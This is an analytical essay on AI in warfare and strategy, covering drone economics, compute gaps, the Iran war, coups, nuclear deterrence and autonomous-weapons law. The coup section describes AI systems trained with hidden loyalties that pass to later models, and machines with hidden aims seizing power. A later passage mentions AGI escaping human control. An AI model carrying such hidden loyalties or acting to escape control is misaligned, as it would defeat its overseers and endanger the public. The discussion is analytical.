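A defender spends about 127 times as much as the attacker if it has only Patriots, but about an eighth as much if it uses interceptor drones, so cheap drones don't always favour the attacker. The interceptor's price also matters less than the value of what it protects. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $300 million aircraft.

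Interceptor drones have a short range and can't stop ballistic missiles, so an attacker can combine drones with ballistic missiles. In July 2026, Iran sent waves of both at an American base in Jordan for five days in a row. *How Iran Adapted Its Attacks as U.S. War Munitions Dwindled* (Schmitt and Cooper, 2026) reports that the defenders used up so many Patriot interceptors that a missile got through on the fifth day and killed three soldiers.

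A rich country can usually afford interceptors, but it can't always get them in time. A base with 72 Patriot interceptors that fired two at each of eight incoming missiles a day would have eight left on the fifth morning, enough for half of that day's attack. ABC News' *6 months of war in Iran has left the Pentagon depleted* (2026) cites an analysis that found a single missile can take roughly two years to build and field.

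Strong states can copy the cheap weapons too. In December 2025, the US military announced that it had sent a squadron of LUCAS drones to the Middle East. They closely resemble the Shahed and cost about $35,000 each.

### How much numbers matter

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple model of the value of numbers in battle around the start of the First World War. He assumed that each side loses weapons at a rate that depends on how many enemy weapons are still firing and how effective each one is. If side A has *A* drones of effectiveness *a*, and side B has *B* drones of effectiveness *b*, then:

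*dA/dt* = −*bB* and *dB/dt* = −*aA*

Multiplying the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB* gives −*abAB* in both cases, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its number, which is why people call this the square law.

A force of 1,000 drones, each twice as effective as the enemy's, has a strength of 2 × 1,000², or 2 million. An enemy with 1,500 ordinary drones has a strength of 1,500², or 2.25 million, and wins. The difference is 250,000, whose square root is 500, so about 500 of its drones survive. The smaller force would have needed drones 2.25 times as effective as the enemy's to draw. The number of drones is squared because extra drones both destroy more of the enemy and give it more targets.

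The law holds only if every drone can reach any enemy and switch to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. In a narrow valley where the drones meet one at a time, each of the better drones would destroy two of the others on average before being lost, so the 1,000 better drones would win with about 250 survivors. Many drones also destroy themselves when they hit something. The damage a fleet of these can do is its number times its hit rate, so doubling the fleet only doubles the damage.

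Lanchester's laws fit real battles poorly. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested them on daily data from the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found in 2004 that no basic version fitted particularly well. Armies hide, retreat and bring in reinforcements, which the equations leave out.

AI could bring drone warfare closer to Lanchester's assumptions, because drones that share information can concentrate on whichever targets remain. That would make large numbers of drones more valuable and favour countries with large factories. But armies have barely used such swarms in combat so far.

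### China's data centres and drone factories

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside.

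The result is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger's true share is probably between 3% and 12%. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects growth to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. But the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, Horinger's share will fall to about 2%.

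Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap in AI compute between the United States and China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American compute at about nine times China's, and the Hoover Institution's *America and China* puts it at roughly seven times. The gap in new domestic chips is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, largely because American export controls limit what Huawei can make.

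China is well ahead in drones. By most estimates, the Chinese company DJI has around 70% of the world market for commercial drones, and both Russia and Ukraine have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and other parts. China used this position against the American manufacturer Skydio in October 2024, imposing sanctions that forced it to ration customers to one battery per drone while it looked for new suppliers. Converting a camera-drone factory to make good weapons takes work, but it is much easier than building a chip industry.

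*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. One reason, according to Parrack, is that more compute can run more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, in the military. Having more compute helps less with the drones themselves, because the small computers they carry are cheap and Russia has kept getting American ones despite sanctions.

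China also has enough compute for many military uses. At 100 copies per chip, the estimate used earlier for a model with 100 billion parameters, Horinger alone could run about 8 million copies at once, roughly four for every active member of China's armed forces. The estimate is generous, but even a tenth as many would be enough to staff many headquarters. The American lead in compute matters more for training the best models and for research that needs enormous numbers of copies. If AI comes to design weapons much better than people can, that lead could outweigh China's lead in drone factories, but in a long war fought with today's drones, the factories probably matter more.

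### Why wide adoption can beat the best model

Armies don't benefit from a model until their staff can use it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. For example, an assistant that makes staff 50% more productive but reaches only a tenth of them raises total output by 5%, while one that makes them 20% more productive and reaches four-fifths raises it by 16%.

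Slow adoption can also cancel out a technical lead. The Hoover Institution puts American models six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American military took two years to bring a new model into general use and China's took one, Chinese staff would have models of the same quality three to six months sooner than American staff.

The Pentagon has tried to avoid this by ordering its offices to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. In May 2026, eight companies could supply such models to its most secret networks, up from one. Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon did not expand its testing, workforce or legal staff to match, and that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects. They expect soldiers to lose trust in models whose failures nobody has studied, and then to stop using them.

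Some adoption is fast, since Maven passed 100,000 users in 2026. Wide adoption also matters more for some uses than for others. In hacking, a few people with the best model might get into a network that thousands with a slightly worse one could not.

### The war that fast targeting did not end

The rapid, Maven-assisted strikes on the first day of the war with Iran killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the mission accomplished in April. In late November, almost nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and some of the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. By then, Khamenei's son led the country.

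International Business Times' *Iran Targets US Forces Three Times In Five Days* (2026) describes attacks on American facilities in Bahrain in mid-November, after a lull of about two months in the fighting. By late August, the Iran war had killed 18 American service members and wounded more than 750, according to ABC News. An American official quoted in Turse's *Iran War Has the U.S. Military on the Brink of a "Breakdown"* (2026) called the conflict "ultimately unsustainable".

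Iran did not need to match American targeting. Joseph Votel, the former head of US Central Command, told ABC News that Iran's strategy was "to extend the war in both time and geography" and had succeeded. Closing the Strait of Hormuz was the most important part of that strategy, and it takes few weapons. If Iran started with 5,000 drones and missiles that could hit a ship and lost 95% of them, it would still have 250. A few hits a month may be enough to keep most tankers away.

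Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use targeting software mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The software doesn't assess whether hitting more targets will lead to victory, and he thinks leaders have confused the two goals. American forces had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan long before Maven could produce target lists, but they won neither war.

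One war can't establish how much AI helps a military. Iran has suffered far more damage than the United States, but nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without Maven. The US government also gave several different reasons for the war, so it is hard to say what would have counted as winning. The war is good evidence that faster strikes do not make up for the lack of an achievable aim. It is weaker evidence about a war between similar powers over something like an island, where destroying the enemy's air defences in the first two days might decide the result.

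### Soldiers who can refuse

AI could also shift power within a country. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to use force for them, and those people can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Some soldiers and commanders deliberately held back, and within hours the lawmakers inside voted to end martial law.

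A plot is also harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose a coup requires telling 1,000 soldiers beforehand, and each has an independent 1% chance of warning the authorities. The chance that none of them does is about 0.004%. If ten people and a fleet of machines could do the same job, that chance would be about 90%.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Such AI could help a small group seize power in three ways.

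- **Open loyalty to a leader.** In a crisis, a president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. If their developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, they may carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. An army might eventually buy weapons that secretly answer to that person.
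- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, or to design and build a robot force of their own.

The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Davidson and his co-authors say that all three routes require AI much more advanced than today's, and that it would currently be very hard to give a prominent model a loyalty without anyone noticing. Today's attack drones still depend on people to supply and launch them, and although they can kill protesters, they can't arrest a minister or run a television station.

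Machines might also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Soldiers have often obeyed orders to shoot civilians, but developers could train every copy of a model to reject any illegal order. Forethought recommends rules of this kind. However, a coup often starts with a dispute about what is legal, such as whether an election was valid, and the AI would have to decide which side to believe. Generals may not want a weapon that can refuse orders during a war. A single person who controls the training can also remove the refusals.

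Competition between AI companies might help too. Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers. If each supplier has a 10% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its product, a force with one supplier has a 10% chance of being wholly compromised. With three suppliers that each supply a third of the force, the chance that at least two are compromised falls to 2.8%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 27%. Using several suppliers is therefore safer only if the loyal two-thirds would fight the compromised third. If they stood aside, as armies have in past coups, using several suppliers could be more dangerous than using one.

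Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that some of them, such as oversight by other branches of government, are beyond one person's control, and that people may never try to seize power if they see no clear opportunity. The plotters also face a risk, because if their machines have hidden aims of their own, a successful coup could hand power to the machines.

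A ruler who already controls the state could use AI to govern with fewer loyal people. This danger is more likely than a company chief with a secretly loyal robot army, which remains speculative, and it needs much less technology. Software can monitor far more cameras and messages than a police force can, and a small guard unit with drones could frighten a large crowd. The ruler would still depend on the guards, but it is easier to keep 5,000 people happy than 500,000.

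### Could a few people kill a city?

Stuart Russell's warning about mass killing also depends on how few people an attack would need. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compared autonomous weapons to Google's search engine, which answers billions of queries by adding computers, not people. His example was the Kargu, a Turkish drone about the size of a football, whose maker advertised that it could track and attack people autonomously. He said a couple of hundred thousand such drones could wipe out a city or an ethnic group.

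Kallenborn, a researcher who studies unconventional weapons, was more worried about losing control of a swarm. If each of 10,000 drones independently has a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target, about ten will do so. If the drones share what they see, one mistake could spread to all 10,000. He considers this lack of control a defining feature of weapons of mass destruction. The gas from a chemical weapon, for example, drifts when the wind changes. Russell, by contrast, has emphasised that attackers could choose their victims precisely. A swarm could be dangerous in either way, but it would have to select targets fairly reliably to be useful for killing one ethnic group.

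Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airfields, gives some idea of how hard an attack with 100,000 drones would be. Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them close to their targets. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and that each drone had its own pilot. Autonomy would remove the need for pilots, but not for the trucks, the smuggling or most of the planning. The larger attack would also use about 850 times as many drones.

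Ten people could still prepare 100,000 drones for launch in about a month if each drone took one minute, or about 1,670 hours in total. At $500 each, the drones would cost $50 million, which is too much for most terrorist groups but little for a government. If half of them reached the city and a fifth of those each killed one person, 10,000 people would die.

That would be an enormous massacre, but a nuclear weapon could kill far more people in a large city. Small quadcopters can usually fly for only about half an hour and have trouble with closed doors and windows. People would go indoors once the attack began, so the last drones would probably kill far fewer than the first. Police might also notice somebody buying 100,000 drones and the explosives to arm them.

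These obstacles matter less to a government that attacks people under its own control. It could buy the drones openly, launch them nearby and send more the next day, and its victims would have no air defences. The organisers of the 1994 Rwandan genocide needed a very large number of ordinary people to help kill at least half a million Tutsi in about 100 days. A government with enough autonomous weapons could kill as many people with far fewer participants.

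## Nuclear deterrence and the pursuit of a decisive lead in AI

A country can't safely conquer a rival that could answer with nuclear weapons, however good its drones and targeting software become. Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the central pillar of deterrence. A country that expected to lose all its nuclear weapons in the first hour would deter nobody, and in a crisis it would be tempted to fire them while it still could.

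Nuclear powers keep missiles in concrete silos, on trucks and in submarines, where they are hard to hit. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) writes that to disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy the silos, trucks and submarines almost at once, keep the rival from launching as soon as it detected the attack, and shoot down any missiles that survived. The attacker's leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

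### Four submarines

If a country has four missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so at least one survives 94% of the time. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 90%, at least one survives only 34% of the time. An American missile submarine normally carries about 90 warheads, so attacking with even a one-in-three chance of missing one would be an enormous gamble. To be 99% sure of destroying all four, the attacker would need a 99.75% chance against each.

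| Chance of destroying each submarine | At least one survives, with one at sea | With four at sea | With eight at sea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Britain usually has only one or two missile submarines on patrol, so a better sensor would threaten it sooner than the United States.

The table assumes that destroying one submarine makes the attacker no more likely to destroy the others. A new kind of sensor could easily break this assumption, since it would probably work against all of them or none. Suppose the attacker has a 40% chance of a breakthrough that exposes every submarine, and otherwise a one-in-six chance of destroying each one. Each submarine still faces a 50% risk overall, but the chance that at least one of the four survives falls from 94% to 60%. A stolen patrol plan would have a similar effect. One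 shared weakness can therefore be more dangerous than a gradual improvement in sonar.

### What it takes to find a submarine

Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar detects the noise a submarine makes, and active sonar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. Analysts simulate many paths the submarine might have taken and adjust the probability of each one as signals arrive, according to Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies. A search that finds nothing also changes the probabilities. If a submarine is equally likely to be in either half of an area, and a search that would detect it 80% of the time finds nothing in the northern half, the chance that it is there falls from 50% to 17%.

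But a day after the last contact, a submarine moving quietly at 9 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 147,000 square kilometres, larger than Greece. Finabel adds that passive sonar can't reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones, and that active sonar is generally worse at it.

AI could pick out a submarine's faint noise from a recording full of waves, whales and cargo ships. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI along with quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and the gains would be incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

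Pimpale expects more from satellites. Radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028. He also suggests lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light, and says it can find submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Detecting a submarine at that depth would be very hard. If clear seawater removes half the light every 20 metres, a pulse travelling 200 metres down and back is halved 20 times, leaving about a millionth of it. Lidar also needs clear weather, and submarines can dive below 200 metres.

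A satellite would see a submarine only briefly, so Pimpale would have underwater drones follow it. A nuclear submarine can travel at over 40 km/h for days, which no small battery-powered drone can match, but the submarine would be noisier at that speed.

A 2025 commentary from City St George's, University of London, agrees with Pimpale that networks of drones and new sensors will make submarines harder to hide. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study that looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". But nobody has publicly shown such a network tracking submarines across an ocean, so Sanchez is probably right about the next decade or two. Longer forecasts are less certain, because AI that speeds up physics research might invent sensors that nobody has anticipated.

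### Launchers on trucks

Russia, China and North Korea also put nuclear missiles on trucks. Satellites can photograph these trucks, but if a satellite passes every ten minutes and an attacker's missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, a truck moving at 60 km/h could be up to 25 km from where the satellite last saw it. More satellites would shorten the time between passes, but the truck could still move up to 15 km during the missile's flight, and the attacker would need to redirect the missile in flight to account for that.

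Trucks can also hide in tunnels or among decoys. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's Scud missiles without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Sensors and software are far better now, yet Iran was still firing ballistic missiles in July 2026, almost five months after the Maven-assisted strikes began. A disarming strike would have to do much better, and do it within minutes. AI could also help the side that is hiding its missiles, and the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends using it for deception.

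### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that securing the American nuclear command network requires better governance and more resilience as well as new equipment. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay them. Missiles fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes, so even a short delay would matter. But delaying an order doesn't always prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

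Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Its main problem, as with Patriots and cheap drones, is that interceptors cost more than the weapons they stop. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence loses the spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the defence would win that race.

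That example assumes only one interceptor per missile, but Pimpale envisions tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, most of which would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in 500 were in range and each missile required two, every extra missile launched from the same place would require 1,000 extra interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost $100 million, 100 times as much as the $1 million missile, so the attacker would again have the cost advantage.

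AI may not cut prices tenfold either. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies and found that research and administration, which AI might largely automate, made up 50 to 70% of their spending. If both became free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of today's level. A tenfold cut would also require building the rockets for 70 to 80% less. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive partly because of the design and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a good reason to expect savings, but it doesn't establish a tenfold cut across whole weapons programmes.

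Pimpale also argues that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could reduce deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo. But that estimate covers only a successful strike, and a single missed submarine would still put the attacker's own cities at risk.

Fear of a disarming strike could do harm long before one was possible. A RAND report quoted by Government Executive (2018) warned that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". China already worries whether its forces would survive a first strike, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, and is building 350 new silos, although silos offer poor protection against one. A worried government could also decide to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

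### Could the first superintelligence win outright?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a state as having this advantage if it can disable every other nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage. He estimates that this would take two to five years once a state's lead in AI was big enough.

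The argument that a small lead could become decisive depends on AI that improves AI. If two countries are six months apart and the leader's AI makes research ten times as fast, the leader will have done five years' worth of research by the time its rival reaches the point where the leader is now. With the twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, the leader would have done only one year's worth.

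RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd examined the possible consequences in a February 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre presented the argument to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), asking what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers "at the touch of a button".

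Mitre's "wonder weapon" is the problem closest to a decisive advantage. His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch one in return. AGI might also shift the balance of power more slowly, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, or escape human control and act for itself. The last problem is instability during the race to develop AGI. Governments may act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, so a mistaken belief could start a war as easily as a correct one.

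There are good reasons to doubt that the winner of the race could overpower everyone else. One is Lee's objection that intelligence alone isn't enough to build weapons. Putting tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit would take time even with a perfect design, and rivals would see the launches.

Testing is another obstacle. An attacker can test a sensor on its own submarines, but it can't rehearse destroying a rival's submarines simultaneously. A simulation would depend on details that the rival keeps secret, and the first full test would be the war itself. A cautious leader might not trust the plan even if the AI that wrote it had been right about everything else.

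Rivals may also catch up before a lead becomes decisive. Lawfare points out that weapons have spread quickly to any country able to build them, and expects AI to spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. A thief today could copy a large AI model in minutes, though China would have less computing power than the United States to run it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through society, and Mitre, like Kane and Chaudhry, considers wide adoption more important than being first.

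These doubts apply least to cyberattacks, which need no factory and could follow soon after a breakthrough. But a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid would still leave its nuclear-armed submarines at sea. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power therefore probably requires a lead that lasts for years, although nobody can rule out a faster route.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If such a lead is possible, other countries have a reason to stop it early. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, turned this idea into a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

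According to this argument, a country in sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a country that lost control of it would endanger them too. Rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully. They could also interfere, because the most advanced projects depend on poorly guarded companies, fragile supply chains and huge data centres. Each country would therefore expect the others to sabotage any attempt it made to build superintelligence, and would hold back.

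Sabotage could begin with spying and small disruptions. For example, hackers might corrupt a project's training data so that the model learns badly and its developers lose weeks looking for the fault. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the later steps as cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Under the proposal, governments would make these steps clear in advance, keep talking about what would trigger them, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would see as an escalation.

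MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, have compared the two. One objection to MAIM is that nobody could count on retaliation or be sure who was responsible for the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM needs neither, since the risk of losing a project can deter a country whoever causes the loss. But small acts of sabotage are also supposed to serve as warnings, and developers will miss the warning if they mistake the sabotage for a software bug.

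Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do, and the Stuxnet attack only delayed Iran's programme.

### Red lines, hidden chips and early strikes

Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that countries be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, says MAIM assumes that AI progress will reach a stage where others can detect it and stop it in time to prevent superintelligence. Most objections to MAIM challenge that assumption.

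"Superintelligence Strategy" draws its main red line at fully autonomous AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". A company could approach this gradually, as AI took over half of its research, then nine-tenths, then nearly everything. Outsiders would struggle to measure how far the shift had gone. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's private data, could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

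Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless. Their example shows that an ambiguous line can work when everyone can quickly see the forbidden act, as they would with a blackout. A change in who does the research inside a company would not be as obvious.

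David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary. A government that needs two months to notice the change and agree on a response could stop a recursion that lasts a year, but not one that lasts three weeks.

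Rivals must also find the computers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that data centres for the most advanced AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, but that may not hold if a project spreads its chips across several sites. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Each of ten sites would then hold about 2,900 chips and draw roughly 4 megawatts with cooling, compared with the gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE. Slow links between sites would make the training less efficient, and superintelligence might take far more computing than this. Even if rivals can see a data centre, they can learn little from the building about what its chips are doing.

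The most serious objection is that governments may be tempted to strike early. If a government thinks sabotage has an 80% chance of working today but only 30% once its rival has fortified its data centres, it has a reason to act now, even if it isn't sure what the rival is building. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it.

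They are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but their remedy would have countries leave their most valuable computers open to attack just after Iran has shown that drones can disable data centres. Companies also must protect their models from thieves and terrorists, and much of that protection would keep out a foreign government's hackers too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

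Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anybody. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a country that tries would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that its defiance could justify harsher measures. They add that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed a determined rival or pushed it towards safer methods. This goal is more modest and more believable than preventing superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* similarly concludes that deterrence might slow AI development but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

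Other researchers at RAND want to make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country confident that its submarines, command network and power grid would survive an attack has less reason to strike a data centre on suspicion. It can also build resilience without knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence, though resilience would not protect it from an unforeseen weapon.

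## International law and the treaty talks

Governments can also make their rivals less frightening by agreeing on limits. No treaty covers autonomous weapons specifically, but international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to them as it does to rifles and bombs. The *Rolling text* (2025) is a working draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It places the law's duties on states and individuals, "not on machines", so the people who build, buy and launch an autonomous drone can break the law, but the drone itself can't.

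### Applying the law to one drone

Suppose a commander wants to send a drone with no radio to hunt for enemy supply trucks along a road.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and it bans weapons that their users can't direct at such targets. The law sets no maximum error rate. In the earlier example, 98% of the detector's alarms were correct on a front that civilians had left, but only 32% were correct where military objects were rare. Using it could be lawful in the first setting but unlawful in the second. Distinction also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but software trained to recognise uniforms may not recognise a white flag.

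The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software might count the people near a truck, but it can't easily judge how much the truck matters, which depends on what the truck carries and what the enemy plans to do next. The commander has to make that judgment before launch, for every truck a drone might find. A cautious commander could forbid attacks within 100 metres of a building.

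Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and call off the attack if they learn that it isn't. They can't call off a drone that has no radio, but they can reduce the risk of attacking civilians by shortening its search. If four civilian vehicles an hour use a road and the software mistakes 2% of them for targets, a drone that searches for 15 minutes meets one on average and has about a 2% chance of attacking it. A munition that waits by the road for 24 hours meets 96, and has an 86% chance of attacking one of them if no real target comes first.

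Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to review whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Governments rarely publish these reviews. AI makes them harder because a review may no longer apply once engineers retrain the software. The December draft would have states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets, which could mean many reviews for the Ukrainian developers who retrain their models quickly.

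### Who answers for an unlawful killing

An autonomous drone sent to attack military trucks might kill a family in a van instead. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly take the blame in such a case. The commander meant to hit the trucks, the programmers didn't choose the road, the manufacturer may have warned about errors, and the drone can't stand trial.

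Those who doubt that this "responsibility gap" exists reply that somebody always decides to launch the weapon. A state also has to make amends for unlawful acts by its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Convicting a person is harder. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for convictions over attacks on civilians. A commander who knew that two out of three alarms would be false might be guilty under either standard. A commander who knew of a 2% risk would probably escape conviction under the International Criminal Court's stricter standard. Convictions may therefore depend on whether the commander saw the test results, which gives a careless commander a reason not to ask for them.

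Blame for the strike in Zaporizhzhia is easier to assign because people reportedly chose the petrol station as the target. It would be harder to assign for the V2U drones that reportedly left their route to attack a gathering of vehicles and civilians, if their software made that choice.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups campaigning for a treaty, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. A delegate quoted in a United Nations transcript from September 2026 said that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible. According to Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), CCW members had already agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force.

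Human control helps, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible for a death. In Minab, a person reportedly approved the strike, but several offices had made the mistakes over about ten years, and the Pentagon has kept its findings secret. The December draft would require states to investigate incidents that may have been unlawful. This requirement could matter as much as human control, because the military that launched a weapon usually holds the evidence.

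### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments want a treaty that bans the most dangerous autonomous weapons and restricts all the others. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and weapons that target people.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the second ban. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would use such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

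The ICRC would let armies use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that can be lawfully targeted while it carries soldiers may be back on its normal route by the time a drone strikes. The rule would also protect petrol stations and would probably stop the commander's drone from attacking any civilian truck that the enemy had borrowed.

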